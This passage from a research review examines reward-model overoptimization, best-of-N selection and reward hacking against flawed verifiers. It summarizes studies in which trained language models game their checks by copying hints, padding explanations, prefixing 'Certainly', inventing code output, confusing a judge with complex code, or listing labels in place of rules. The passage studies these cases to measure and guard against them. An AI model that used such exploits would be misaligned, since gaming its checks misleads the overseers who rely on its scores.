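Direct judges may have done better partly because the gold judge also answers at once. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best versions in two of the settings, the policies trained with direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of these two settings, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a direct judge opened with the same line. The experiments didn't include best-of-N, but a policy that repeats itself this much may give a verifier little variety to choose from.

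### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More data helped after that, but the coefficients followed no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

gain in gold reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

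M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL budget, the maximum KL divergence from the starting policy allowed during optimization.

The rule comes from a simple model. There is a fixed collection of possible answers, and their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant. The training data consist of M pairs, each labelled with the better answer. Two limits then apply:

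- A policy that stays within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K). This is the same square root that appears in Gao and colleagues' curves.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer. The best a method can do is to find the top answer among the compared ones, which gives an average gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

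The smaller limit applies, so a larger budget doesn't help once the information in the data is used up, nor do more data help if the policy isn't allowed to change.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N at many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

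The exact form is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, √log M still explained at least about 95% of the variation. It fit the larger proxies better than log M did, but log M fit this proxy slightly better. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so the gains might come as much from more varied prompts as from more comparisons.

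Under either form, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data. This doesn't give a value of N for a particular verifier, partly because p, which measures how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, is unknown in practice. The bounds also leave a wide range for N. With M = 300,000 and p = 1%, the gain the theory guarantees stops growing at an N of about 20, while the upper limit on the gain keeps growing until about 16,000.

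The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a decline. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. It is therefore right on average about whichever answers a policy favours, so extra optimization does no harm. Real reward models are less reliable. The experiment measured the height of the peak and how that height grows with M, but it didn't test whether the peak occurs where K is close to log(pM).

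### Learned verifiers on problems with known answers

Researchers don't need a gold reward model when problems have checkable answers. Besides its simulations, *Whether or Where?* reports results for 13 learned reward models, each selecting among up to 32 answers per problem in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were at least as accurate as the average answer.

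The other six were all on the coding benchmark MBPP+. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, accuracy fell with every increase in N and ended 7.6 to 17.1 points below that of a single sample. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so a large reward model can fail this way too. Another was Starling-7B, whose scores had shown no clear sign of heavy tails on ordinary text. This fits the suggestion that overoptimization can come from errors that depend on the kind of answer.

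On these tasks, overoptimization was rare, but it could begin with the second sample. The 59 other combinations might still decline at N above 32. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model's accuracy on mathematics fell by 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256 when the model was given the answers without the questions. When it was also given the questions, its accuracy did not clearly decline.

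### The limits of resampling

Stroebl and colleagues studied pass/fail verifiers in systems that keep sampling programs until one passes or the attempts run out. They used the original tests from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks as verifiers, and extended test suites to determine which passing programs were correct.

Accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, as in best-of-N with a pass-or-fail verifier. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share was lower for weaker models, and several models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. The false passes came mostly from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks examined, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

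How many attempts are worthwhile depends on the cost of a false pass, relative to a value of 1 for a correct program and 0 for no program. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy and the policy solves them 87% of the time, while it solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results:

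| Maximum attempts | Correct | False pass | No program | Value if a false pass costs 1 | Value if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

The best number of attempts is two if a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, and one if it does four times as much. Above about five times, it is better not to use the model at all. More attempts don't help because most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, which leaves mainly hard tasks for later attempts. Each attempt at a hard task has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a false pass, so further attempts do more harm than good on average whenever a false pass does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct program does good.

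The measured results were similar but less uniform. At a cost of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models in the main comparison. At lower costs, it was much higher for some model families, such as Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

This decline differs from the one in Gao and colleagues' curves because the share of correct programs in the table keeps rising with more attempts. The value falls only because false passes also replace cases where the system would have returned nothing. If a false pass does no more harm than a missing program, extra attempts never lower the value here.

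### Why selection and training curves don't combine

Each of these experiments varies either selection or training. The best-of-N and resampling experiments select from a fixed policy. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs and the direct alignment experiments evaluate a trained policy without a selection step. Aouad and colleagues also tested a stand-in for KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which reweights the starting policy's answers without any training. None of these studies trains a policy to improve the quality of its selected answer and then selects from that policy with different values of N.

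It is tempting to estimate the combined effect by adding the divergence from training to the divergence from selection, then reading the gold reward off a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues do something similar for repeated rounds of training with fresh reward models. They assume that the values of d add up and that α and β stay the same, and they present both as simplifying assumptions. The exact relation is

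KL(selected ‖ start) = KL(selected ‖ trained) + average of log(trained/start)

Here "trained" and "start" are the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to an answer. The last average is taken over the selected answers, which may be the ones that training changed most or least. It can therefore differ from the divergence from training, which is the same average taken over the trained policy's own answers.

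The sum can therefore be too low or too high. In the earlier example, selecting the best of four from a perfect imitation of best-of-16 amounts to best-of-64, which has a divergence of 3.2 nats. The separate divergences are about 1.8 and 0.6 nats, and their unrounded values add up to only 2.5. Adding the values of d and squaring the total would give 4.6 nats.

Training and selection can also cancel each other out. Suppose a policy starts with two equally likely answers, and training raises the probability of the first to 90%. If a verifier that scores the second answer higher then selects the best of seven samples, the first answer comes out 48% of the time. The output distribution is then only 0.001 nats from the starting policy, although the divergences from training and selection add up to 0.93 nats.

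Even the exact total KL divergence wouldn't determine the gold reward, because selection and training follow different curves. With the invented coefficients used above, 6.25 nats gives a gain of 0.75 through best-of-N but 0.66 through reinforcement learning. One of the researchers who fitted these curves later said in an online discussion that Gao and colleagues used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had. Training for best-of-N selection could also change the coefficients. Measuring the effect directly would require applying best-of-N with several values of N at several stages of training, and grading every selected answer with an independent check.

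## Experiments that train models for selection

Experiments on selection-aware training report accuracy, test scores or win rates, and none described here counts exploits directly. They still provide evidence about reward hacking, because exploits that displace good answers lower any score from an independent check. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on whether something other than the verifier graded the selected answers, and whether the experiment included a comparison model trained on the same reward without accounting for selection.

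### A verifier that misses correct solutions

Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and kept 500 problems for testing. The verifier was a separate 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained to recognise correct solutions using data generated by a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mistakes in its training data therefore came from a different model than the mistakes it had to judge.

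Before training any policy, Chow and colleagues varied N and the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random as it rises. Pass@N rose with N, as it must, but best-of-N accuracy rose with N only at very low temperatures. Otherwise it generally fell as N grew, and faster at higher temperatures. Chow and colleagues suggest that random sampling produces more bad solutions and that the verifier wrongly scores some of them highest. Larger policy and reward models, with 9 billion parameters, showed less of this overoptimization.

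The training experiments used a temperature of 1.0 by default. At that setting, selection still helped the untrained 2-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from about 22% for a single sample to 26.8% for the best of 32. But at least one of the 32 samples was correct on 60.0% of problems (pass@32). The verifier therefore picked a wrong solution on 33.2% of problems even though a correct one was available, which is more than half of the problems it could have gotten right. A policy trained against this verifier had many errors it could learn to exploit or avoid.

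### Two changes at once

With this verifier, BoN-RL-V performed best. It rewards the model when the solution the verifier selects is correct. Training with N = 32 raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%. On 500 problems, the best-of-32 gain is 20 more correct answers. Each best-of-32 accuracy has a standard error of about two points, but the difference between them is more certain than that implies because both models were tested on the same problems.

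Ordinary training on the verifier's score, which Chow and colleagues call RL-V, performed poorly. They say reward hacking is the likely cause. That is plausible, but they report only accuracy, not the verifier's score, which would help distinguish reward hacking from failed training. Reward hacking would raise the score while accuracy fell, whereas a training run that simply failed would not raise it.

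It is tempting to treat the difference between RL-V and BoN-RL-V as the benefit of selection awareness. However, BoN-RL-V changes both the objective and the reward:

| Training reward | Ordinary training | Selection-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | RL-V: poor best-of-N accuracy | No run |
| Correctness | RL-S: pass@32 slightly below 60.0%, no best-of-N result | BoN-RL-V: best-of-32 accuracy of 30.8% |

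Comparing RL-S with BoN-RL-V would isolate selection awareness if the learned verifier selected from both models' outputs. Chow and colleagues don't include RL-S in their best-of-N results for the 2-billion-parameter model. For the 9-billion-parameter model, they plot a curve labelled "RL N=1" without saying which reward was used in training. At that size, BoN-RL-V, trained with N = 8, again had the highest best-of-N accuracy.

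The change of reward could account for most of the difference. In the toy model with β = 0.5, the counterpart of BoN-RL-V returned correct answers 73 percentage points more often than the counterpart of RL-V, and ordinary training on the true reward was enough to gain 60 of those points. The proportions may differ in real models, but the example shows why beating RL-V is weak evidence about the effect of selection awareness alone.

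The supervised experiments come closer to a matched comparison. Plain fine-tuning and BoN-SFT both train the model to imitate correct solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the same verifier selects from both trained models' outputs. Plain fine-tuning made the model worse, which Chow and colleagues attribute to overfitting or poor generalization. BoN-SFT improved best-of-N accuracy, and training with a larger N improved it more. But the version trained with N = 32 also had the best pass@N, which doesn't depend on the verifier. At least part of its advantage therefore came from better or more varied solutions rather than from adapting to the verifier's errors.

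### Did the policy learn to tolerate the verifier's errors?

Chow and colleagues present their training as a way to make a policy robust to verifier errors. The best evidence comes from comparing BoN-RL-V with two other selection-aware methods, BoN-RL-S and BoN-RLB, which also learn from correctness but select with the true reward during training instead of the verifier. When the learned verifier selected the answers after training, both methods beat the untrained model but did substantially worse than BoN-RL-V. Training with the verifier that will later select the answers seems to help.

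BoN-RL-S produced the opposite pattern on pass@32, which it raised from 60.0% to 67.0%. BoN-RL-V didn't significantly change pass@32. Combining these figures shows how often the verifier passed over a correct solution:

| Model | At least one of 32 correct | Selected solution correct | Correct solution available but not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.0% | 26.8% | 33.2% |
| BoN-RL-V | about 60% | 30.8% | about 29% |
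| BoN-RL-S | 67.0% | between 26.8% and 30.8% | between 36% and 40% |

Training for pass@32 with a reliable check raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 32 samples by seven percentage points, but the share for which the verifier selected a correct final answer rose by less than four points. The verifier overlooked correct solutions more often after training, probably because many of the newly solvable problems had only one or two correct solutions among the 32.

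Most of the improvement that makes BoN-RL-V look robust in the table is what one would expect if the policy had become better at mathematics while the verifier remained as easy to fool as before. The single-sample results suggest that choosing one of the 32 solutions at random, without the verifier, would also have raised accuracy from about 22% to 26%. The verifier's advantage over a random choice was about 4.8 points both before and after training. Chow and colleagues describe the gains as more pronounced at larger N, so the rounded figures may hide a small increase in that advantage.

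Other results are consistent with robustness without establishing it:

- **Stronger selection in training.** Of the values 4, 8, 16 and 32, training with N = 32 gave the best accuracy, and it helped at every N from 1 to 32. If selection-aware training on the true reward taught exploits, a larger N should eventually have hurt. But a larger N also gives the policy more solutions to learn from at each step.
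- **Higher temperatures.** BoN-RL-V beat the untrained model at temperatures of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5, and its accuracy fell less as temperature rose. Chow and colleagues interpret this as adaptation to the verifier's failures. Reinforcement learning often makes models more confident, however, and a higher temperature changes a confident model's answers less.
- **A different selector.** One experiment switches selectors between training and testing. Its caption states that the true reward selects at test time, which should give accuracies near 60% at N = 32, but the plot's scale ends at around 30%. The caption may have the two selectors reversed, so the plot is hard to use as evidence.

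In an appendix, Chow and colleagues also describe an experiment that happened to test selecting twice. They had the verifier choose the best of 16 solutions from the untrained model, trained a model to imitate the chosen solutions, and then applied best-of-N to that model. With perfect imitation, best-of-32 from this model would have been equivalent to best-of-512 from the untrained model. Its accuracy still rose above the untrained model's but stayed below BoN-RL-V's. Selecting twice therefore did no net harm at this scale. Training on all 16 solutions, good and bad, also helped, so the additional fine-tuning may explain some of the gain.

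A direct test of robustness would measure the share of wrong solutions that get high verifier scores. If training had taught the policy to avoid the verifier's errors, that share should have fallen. The experiment already scores each solution with the verifier and compares the solution's answer with the known one, which is all this test requires.

### Training and selecting with the same tests

For programming, Chow and colleagues trained on the MBPP benchmark and tested on HumanEval, using test cases as both selector and reward. BoN-RLB(P), trained with N = 8, raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1% (nine more of HumanEval's 164 problems), while ordinary training lowered it to 59.8% (three fewer).

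This comparison isolates selection awareness reasonably well, but its measure is weak. Some wrong programs, such as the faulty list function, pass HumanEval's short test suites, and pass@16 gives a model 16 chances to produce one. The model could therefore have passed some of the nine additional problems with wrong programs. Chow and colleagues report no results on the extended test suites that Liu and colleagues had already built for the same problems.

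The pass@N gains also depend on the training settings. For mathematics, where known answers make the check reliable, BoN-RL-S reached 67.0% after training with N = 32, compared with 60.0% for the untrained model. After training with N = 16, BoN-RL-S reached 58%, and BoN-RLB and BoN-RLB(P) reached 60%, so none of the three beat the untrained model. Chow and colleagues suggest that the large weights in BoN-RLB make it less stable as N grows, and that the approximation behind BoN-RL-S somewhat reduces its accuracy.

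Bagirov and colleagues ran a larger set of coding experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on 2,490 problems from the CodeContests benchmark. During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and the reward for each attempt was the share of tests it passed. For evaluation, they sampled 256 programs per problem and estimated max@128, the average best score among 128 attempts.

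Their off-policy method, which corrects for reused samples, had the highest max@128 on four of five benchmarks. On MBPP it scored 71.0%, compared with 67.3% for the next-best method and 61.9% for the untrained model. The other methods were also selection-aware, but some scored below the untrained model. One, based on the preferred estimator from *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, did so on all five benchmarks, scoring 48.4% on MBPP. An objective that matches deployment isn't sufficient if the training signal is too noisy or the algorithm handles reused samples badly.

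The comparison with ordinary training appears in an appendix and covers two benchmarks. All figures are average shares of tests passed:

| Model | CodeContests, max@1 | CodeContests, max@128 | LiveCodeBench, max@1 | LiveCodeBench, max@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
| Selection-aware, one pass | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |
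| Ordinary, four passes | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |

The two one-pass runs share a starting model, a reward and the number of updates per batch, so they are close to the matched pair needed to answer the question. Compared with ordinary training, selection-aware training scored 1.7 points higher at max@128 on CodeContests and 0.8 higher on LiveCodeBench, but 3.1 and 0.5 points lower on single attempts. These differences are all smaller than the 3.7 points that separate the selection-aware methods on MBPP. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training beat one pass of the selection-aware method on both measures, but there is no four-pass selection-aware run for comparison.

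For this matched pair, Bagirov and colleagues describe no hidden tests beyond the benchmarks' own and no audit of the passing programs. Testing on separate benchmarks offers some protection, since a trick that fits the tests of one training problem is unlikely to work on new problems, but it protects less against general habits. For example, a model that learns to handle only small or simple inputs could score well on any benchmark with short test suites.

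Their results do allow a check on partial credit, because they also report pass@128, which counts only programs that pass every test. On MBPP, selection-aware training raised pass@128 by 9.5 points, about as much as it raised max@128, so the improvement came from programs that pass in full. CodeForces is different:

| CodeForces | Untrained | Selection-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Best share of tests passed in 128 attempts | 22.6% | 25.5% |
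| At least one full pass in 128 attempts | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Only about a tenth of the trained model's score on CodeForces comes from programs that pass all the tests. The rest comes from programs that pass only some of them. For example, a program that always prints "NO" could earn partial credit on a yes-or-no problem. The system can detect that these programs failed, so they aren't false passes, but they show that the graded score can improve with hardly any increase in solved problems.

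Dropping partial credit isn't an easy remedy. When Bagirov and colleagues used ordinary training with a reward only for passing every test, pass@1 on CodeContests fell from 21.1% to 9.2%, whereas it rose to 25.7% with partial credit.

### A larger judge for a reward model

Open-ended answers have no answer key or test suite. Balashankar and colleagues trained models to give helpful replies, give harmless replies and summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model were both versions of PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, and a larger version, PaLM 2 M, was the judge. The main measure was the win rate, meaning how often the trained model's answer was judged better than the starting model's after best-of-N selection from both.

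With the steep reward exp(10u), best-of-4 win rates exceeded those of the best competing method by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. For harmlessness, Balashankar and colleagues considered an attacker who samples several answers and keeps the worst. Training against this worst-of-4 selection improved the win rate by up to 5%.

The advantage persisted at other values of N. For helpfulness, the milder reward exp(5u) worked better at N = 2 and exp(10u) at N = 4, as the theory predicted, and both beat the competing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32. The gains on helpfulness and summaries were larger at N = 32 than at N = 4. The steep rewards also did better when the system kept sampling, up to 32 times, until an answer's reward exceeded the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers.

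Balashankar and colleagues compared their selection-aware method with methods including BOND, GRPO and ordinary reinforcement learning on raw scores. The most informative comparison is with GRPO, which received the same number of scored samples. The two methods had comparable win rates on single answers, and the selection-aware method won at best-of-4. This result is expected if the steep reward improves the top answers in particular, although the two training algorithms also differed in other ways.

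The same reward model's scores define both the objective and the reward, as in the toy model, where this favoured rare exploits. If training had favoured such exploits on a large scale here, and the judge could recognise them, the selection-aware policies should have lost their advantage, but they kept it. Either there were few such exploits, the KL penalty kept them rare, or the judge shared the reward model's errors.

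The judge is only partly independent of the smaller model. It is separate and larger, so it can correct mistakes that only the smaller model makes, but both come from the same family and learned from the same preference datasets. If the people who labelled those datasets favoured long or confident answers regardless of quality, both models could have learned that preference, and a policy that exploited it would score well on both.

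A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of three independent normal variables, each with a standard deviation of 1: true quality, an error it shares with the judge, and an error of its own. The judge's score includes only the first two. Best-of-32 raises the reward model's score by 3.59 on average, with 1.20 coming from each part. The judge's score rises by 2.39, twice the real improvement, because it counts the shared error as quality.

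The judge agreed with 76.4% to 77.7% of human preferences on the three tasks. Balashankar and colleagues compare this with agreement among human raters, which is often below 77%. These rates support using the judge on ordinary answers, but they don't measure the errors it shares with the reward model, especially on kinds of answers that appear only after training. A better safeguard would be human ratings of the selected answers, or judges from different model families, like the three that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

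Balashankar and colleagues don't specify whether the reward model or the judge picks the best of the N answers in their evaluation. If the judge picks, the reward model's errors can affect training but not selection, so the experiment doesn't test deployment behind a flawed verifier. They also compare optimization methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model, which Gao and colleagues advise against.

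### Variety that a verifier has to sort through

Studies of pass@k training usually rely on exact checks. Mahajan and colleagues compared five jointly trained policies, each contributing one answer, with a single policy that answers five times. The five policies solved 80.3% of Sudoku puzzles in five attempts, and the single policy solved 74.2%. Giving the single policy five times as many trainable parameters did not change its result. The five policies also did better on the other three tasks, which involved arithmetic expressions, logic puzzles and word problems.

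They achieved this by specialising. On 44.0% of the Sudoku examples, exactly one of the five policies succeeded, while all five succeeded on only 6.0%. When only one attempt was allowed, the single policy was more accurate on most tasks. Barakat and colleagues found the same trade-off with a mathematics model, and the coding experiments show it too.

A system with a reliable verifier returns a correct answer whether one or all five of its candidates are correct, but with a faulty verifier it is less accurate when fewer are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts 10% of the others, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers. If all five candidates are correct, the system always returns a correct one. If only one is correct, the system returns it about 82% of the time. Pass@k training that relies on rare successes therefore leaves a system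 more exposed to verifier errors, even though the training never rewards an exploit. The result for BoN-RL-S with the learned verifier fits this explanation.

Mahajan and colleagues don't measure this downside. Specialised policies might also make different mistakes from one another. That would help if a verifier could compare the answers, but it would hurt if one policy specialised in answers the verifier overrates.

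In their word-problem experiments, the single policy trained for pass@5 became unstable late in two of three runs, and in one of them pass@5 fell from 83.9% to 65.4%. The training reward was correctness, which the evaluation also measured, so reward hacking doesn't explain the fall. Instability alone can therefore lower accuracy after reinforcement learning, and it might also explain the poor result of RL-V, the run that Chow and colleagues suspect of reward hacking.

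### The comparison that remains to be made

None of these studies trains selection-aware and selection-unaware policies against the same flawed verifier and counts exploits with an independent check. Bagirov and colleagues compared nearly matched training runs but used no check beyond the benchmark tests. Balashankar and colleagues used a second judge, but it was trained on the same preferences as the reward model. Chow and colleagues had reliable answers for mathematics but didn't train a selection-aware policy on the verifier's score.

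The mathematics experiment would need only one more training run to fill that gap. That run would use best-of-32 training with the verifier's score as the reward, and its results would be compared with those of RL-V. Evaluating RL-S with best-of-N would complete the other comparison. For code, rerunning the selected programs on larger test suites would separate correct programs from false passes without new training.

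On present evidence, training on the true reward of the selected answer can improve results when the verifier choosing that answer is imperfect. Training on the verifier's score has also improved results, but only on measures that could share the verifier's mistakes.

| Arrangement | Independent check | Result | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier selects, correctness is the reward (Chow and colleagues, BoN-RL-V) | Known mathematical answers | Best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8% | Whether ordinary training on correctness does as well behind the same verifier, and whether wrong solutions with high scores became rarer |
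| Correctness selects and rewards, a learned verifier selects at deployment (Chow and colleagues, BoN-RL-S) | Known mathematical answers | Pass@32 rose from 60.0% to 67.0%, with a smaller gain behind the verifier | Ordinary training on correctness behind the same verifier |
| Test cases select and reward (Chow and colleagues, BoN-RLB(P)) | None beyond HumanEval's tests | Pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1% | How many newly solved problems are false passes |
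| Share of tests passed selects and rewards (Bagirov and colleagues) | None beyond the benchmarks' tests | Max@128 was 0.8 to 1.7 points above ordinary training after one pass | False passes, and longer selection-aware training |
| Reward model's scores define both the selection objective and the reward (Balashankar and colleagues) | Larger judge trained on the same preference data | Best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% and 8% higher than the best competing method's | Human ratings or an unrelated judge |
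| Exact check selects and rewards (Mahajan and colleagues) | The check is itself reliable | Sudoku pass@5 was 80.3% with five policies and 74.2% with one | Selection by a faulty verifier |

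## Experiments that train against faulty verifiers

Several experiments from 2026 show how much reward hacking ordinary training produces when the model is trained on single samples, with no selection step. This is the baseline for judging whether training for best-of-N selection amplifies reward hacking. The experiments reward a language model with a flawed verifier's score, then grade its answers with a separate, more reliable check.

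### Acceptance rises while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

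Correctness falls when the exploits' share of accepted answers grows enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the exploits' share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 50%, correct answers fall from 35% to 30%. In Moya and colleagues' simulation, correctness declined throughout when exploits made up half of the acceptable answers, the same share as in the fine-tuning mixture. Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

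The damage also depends on what the model does to trigger the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, and the researchers planted errors by making the verifier accept any answer that contained a certain word. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Verifier used in training | Single answers correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 86.2% |
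| Reliable | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| Also accepts answers with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% |
| Also accepts answers with "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% |

With "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and mostly still worked through the sum. Nearly every answer passed, which left little to learn from, so its accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the model wrote code and then made up the code's output, so training rewarded a habit that prevented it from solving the problem.

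The "Certainly" model is 21 points behind the reliably trained one on single answers, but only one point behind when each gets 16 attempts (last column). A reliable verifier could therefore recover most of the loss by selecting among 16 answers. The faulty verifier couldn't, because it accepts nearly all of them, so selection would be almost random and accuracy would stay at about 64%.

### Over-generous scores and weak judges

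*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied graded scores with a task where a program can compute an explanation's quality exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and the model explains the decision by citing some of the request's ten features. The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers).

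One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing every feature always satisfies this test. If three features matter and the explanation cites eight, the faulty verifier gives full marks, but the exact reward is only about 0.55. Another faulty verifier measured recall and ignored precision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, starting from a true reward of 0.731:

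| Verifier used in training | True reward afterwards | Features cited, start to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (two runs) | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency only (two runs) | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| 15% random errors per feature (two runs) | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| One access rule missing (two runs) | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |

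In the first sufficiency run, the faulty verifier's score on new cases was 0.940, while the true reward fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. Random verifier errors reduced the true reward about as much, but the model didn't pad its explanations, and the noisy verifier's score fell too. A low true reward alone is therefore weak evidence of hacking. The verifier with a missing rule did little harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

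The size of the effect is uncertain. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and several model settings, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward relative to exact training in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the drop was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

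Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with their reference panel of three models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. The table shows their exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected:

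| Judge used in training | Medical | Scientific |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

These rates could rise even if the number of exploits stayed the same, because once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, a larger share of new credits will be false. However, the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. It peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar rise in exploitation with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

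The kinds of mistake the judge made hardly changed during training, which mostly made the existing ones more frequent. About a third of the false credits came from criteria with several requirements, where the judge gave credit to answers that met only some of them. Other common mistakes were inferring a claim that the answer never stated and accepting an answer on roughly the right topic. A better judge also didn't fix the criteria. *Checking the Checkers* reports from the same study that, even after training with the strong judge, judges that rated answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

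### Exploits that nobody planted

*ARE* (2025), a report from Meta on a platform for training software agents, describes an unplanned case. In some tasks, an agent had to search simulated phone apps and then take one action that changed something, such as sending the answer to the user. A language model judged the free text in that action, and its verdict was part of the reward. During early training runs, the agent learned to fill the text with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. The developers stopped this by adding a check on the text's style.

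*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on the same platform and reports that its verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts. This kind of test could easily miss the weakness that the earlier agent found, because an agent that hasn't trained against the judge is unlikely to write strings that exploit it.

A model can also exploit a verifier that applies its test correctly. In the logic tasks of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checks only whether the model's output gives each example the right label. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of giving a rule. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

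However, natural errors don't always spread. *Checking the Checkers* also summarises a study by Zhang in which incomplete tests for the MBPP programming problems inflated the training reward. Over 800 steps, the policy didn't become more likely to write wrong programs that were rewarded, and its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

So ordinary training sometimes makes exploits dominant and sometimes has little effect on them. The experiments suggest several conditions that determine which happens. None of them tests selection-aware training, so we can only infer from its objective how it would change each condition.

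### Whether the policy already writes the exploit

Some language models that judge mathematics accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first. For each pattern, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it before training by how often the judge accepted it. Of 36 training runs with seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. The product correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12, compared with six for the judge's acceptance rate alone and two for the policy's writing rate alone.

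Both factors matter because a policy can learn only from exploits that it writes and the judge rewards. In the runs with exploitation, the judge rewarded between 234 and 804 answers containing a pattern before that pattern spread. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns through fine-tuning because the original model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The results are strong evidence about which of several available exploits spreads first, but not about how often models find exploits on their own.

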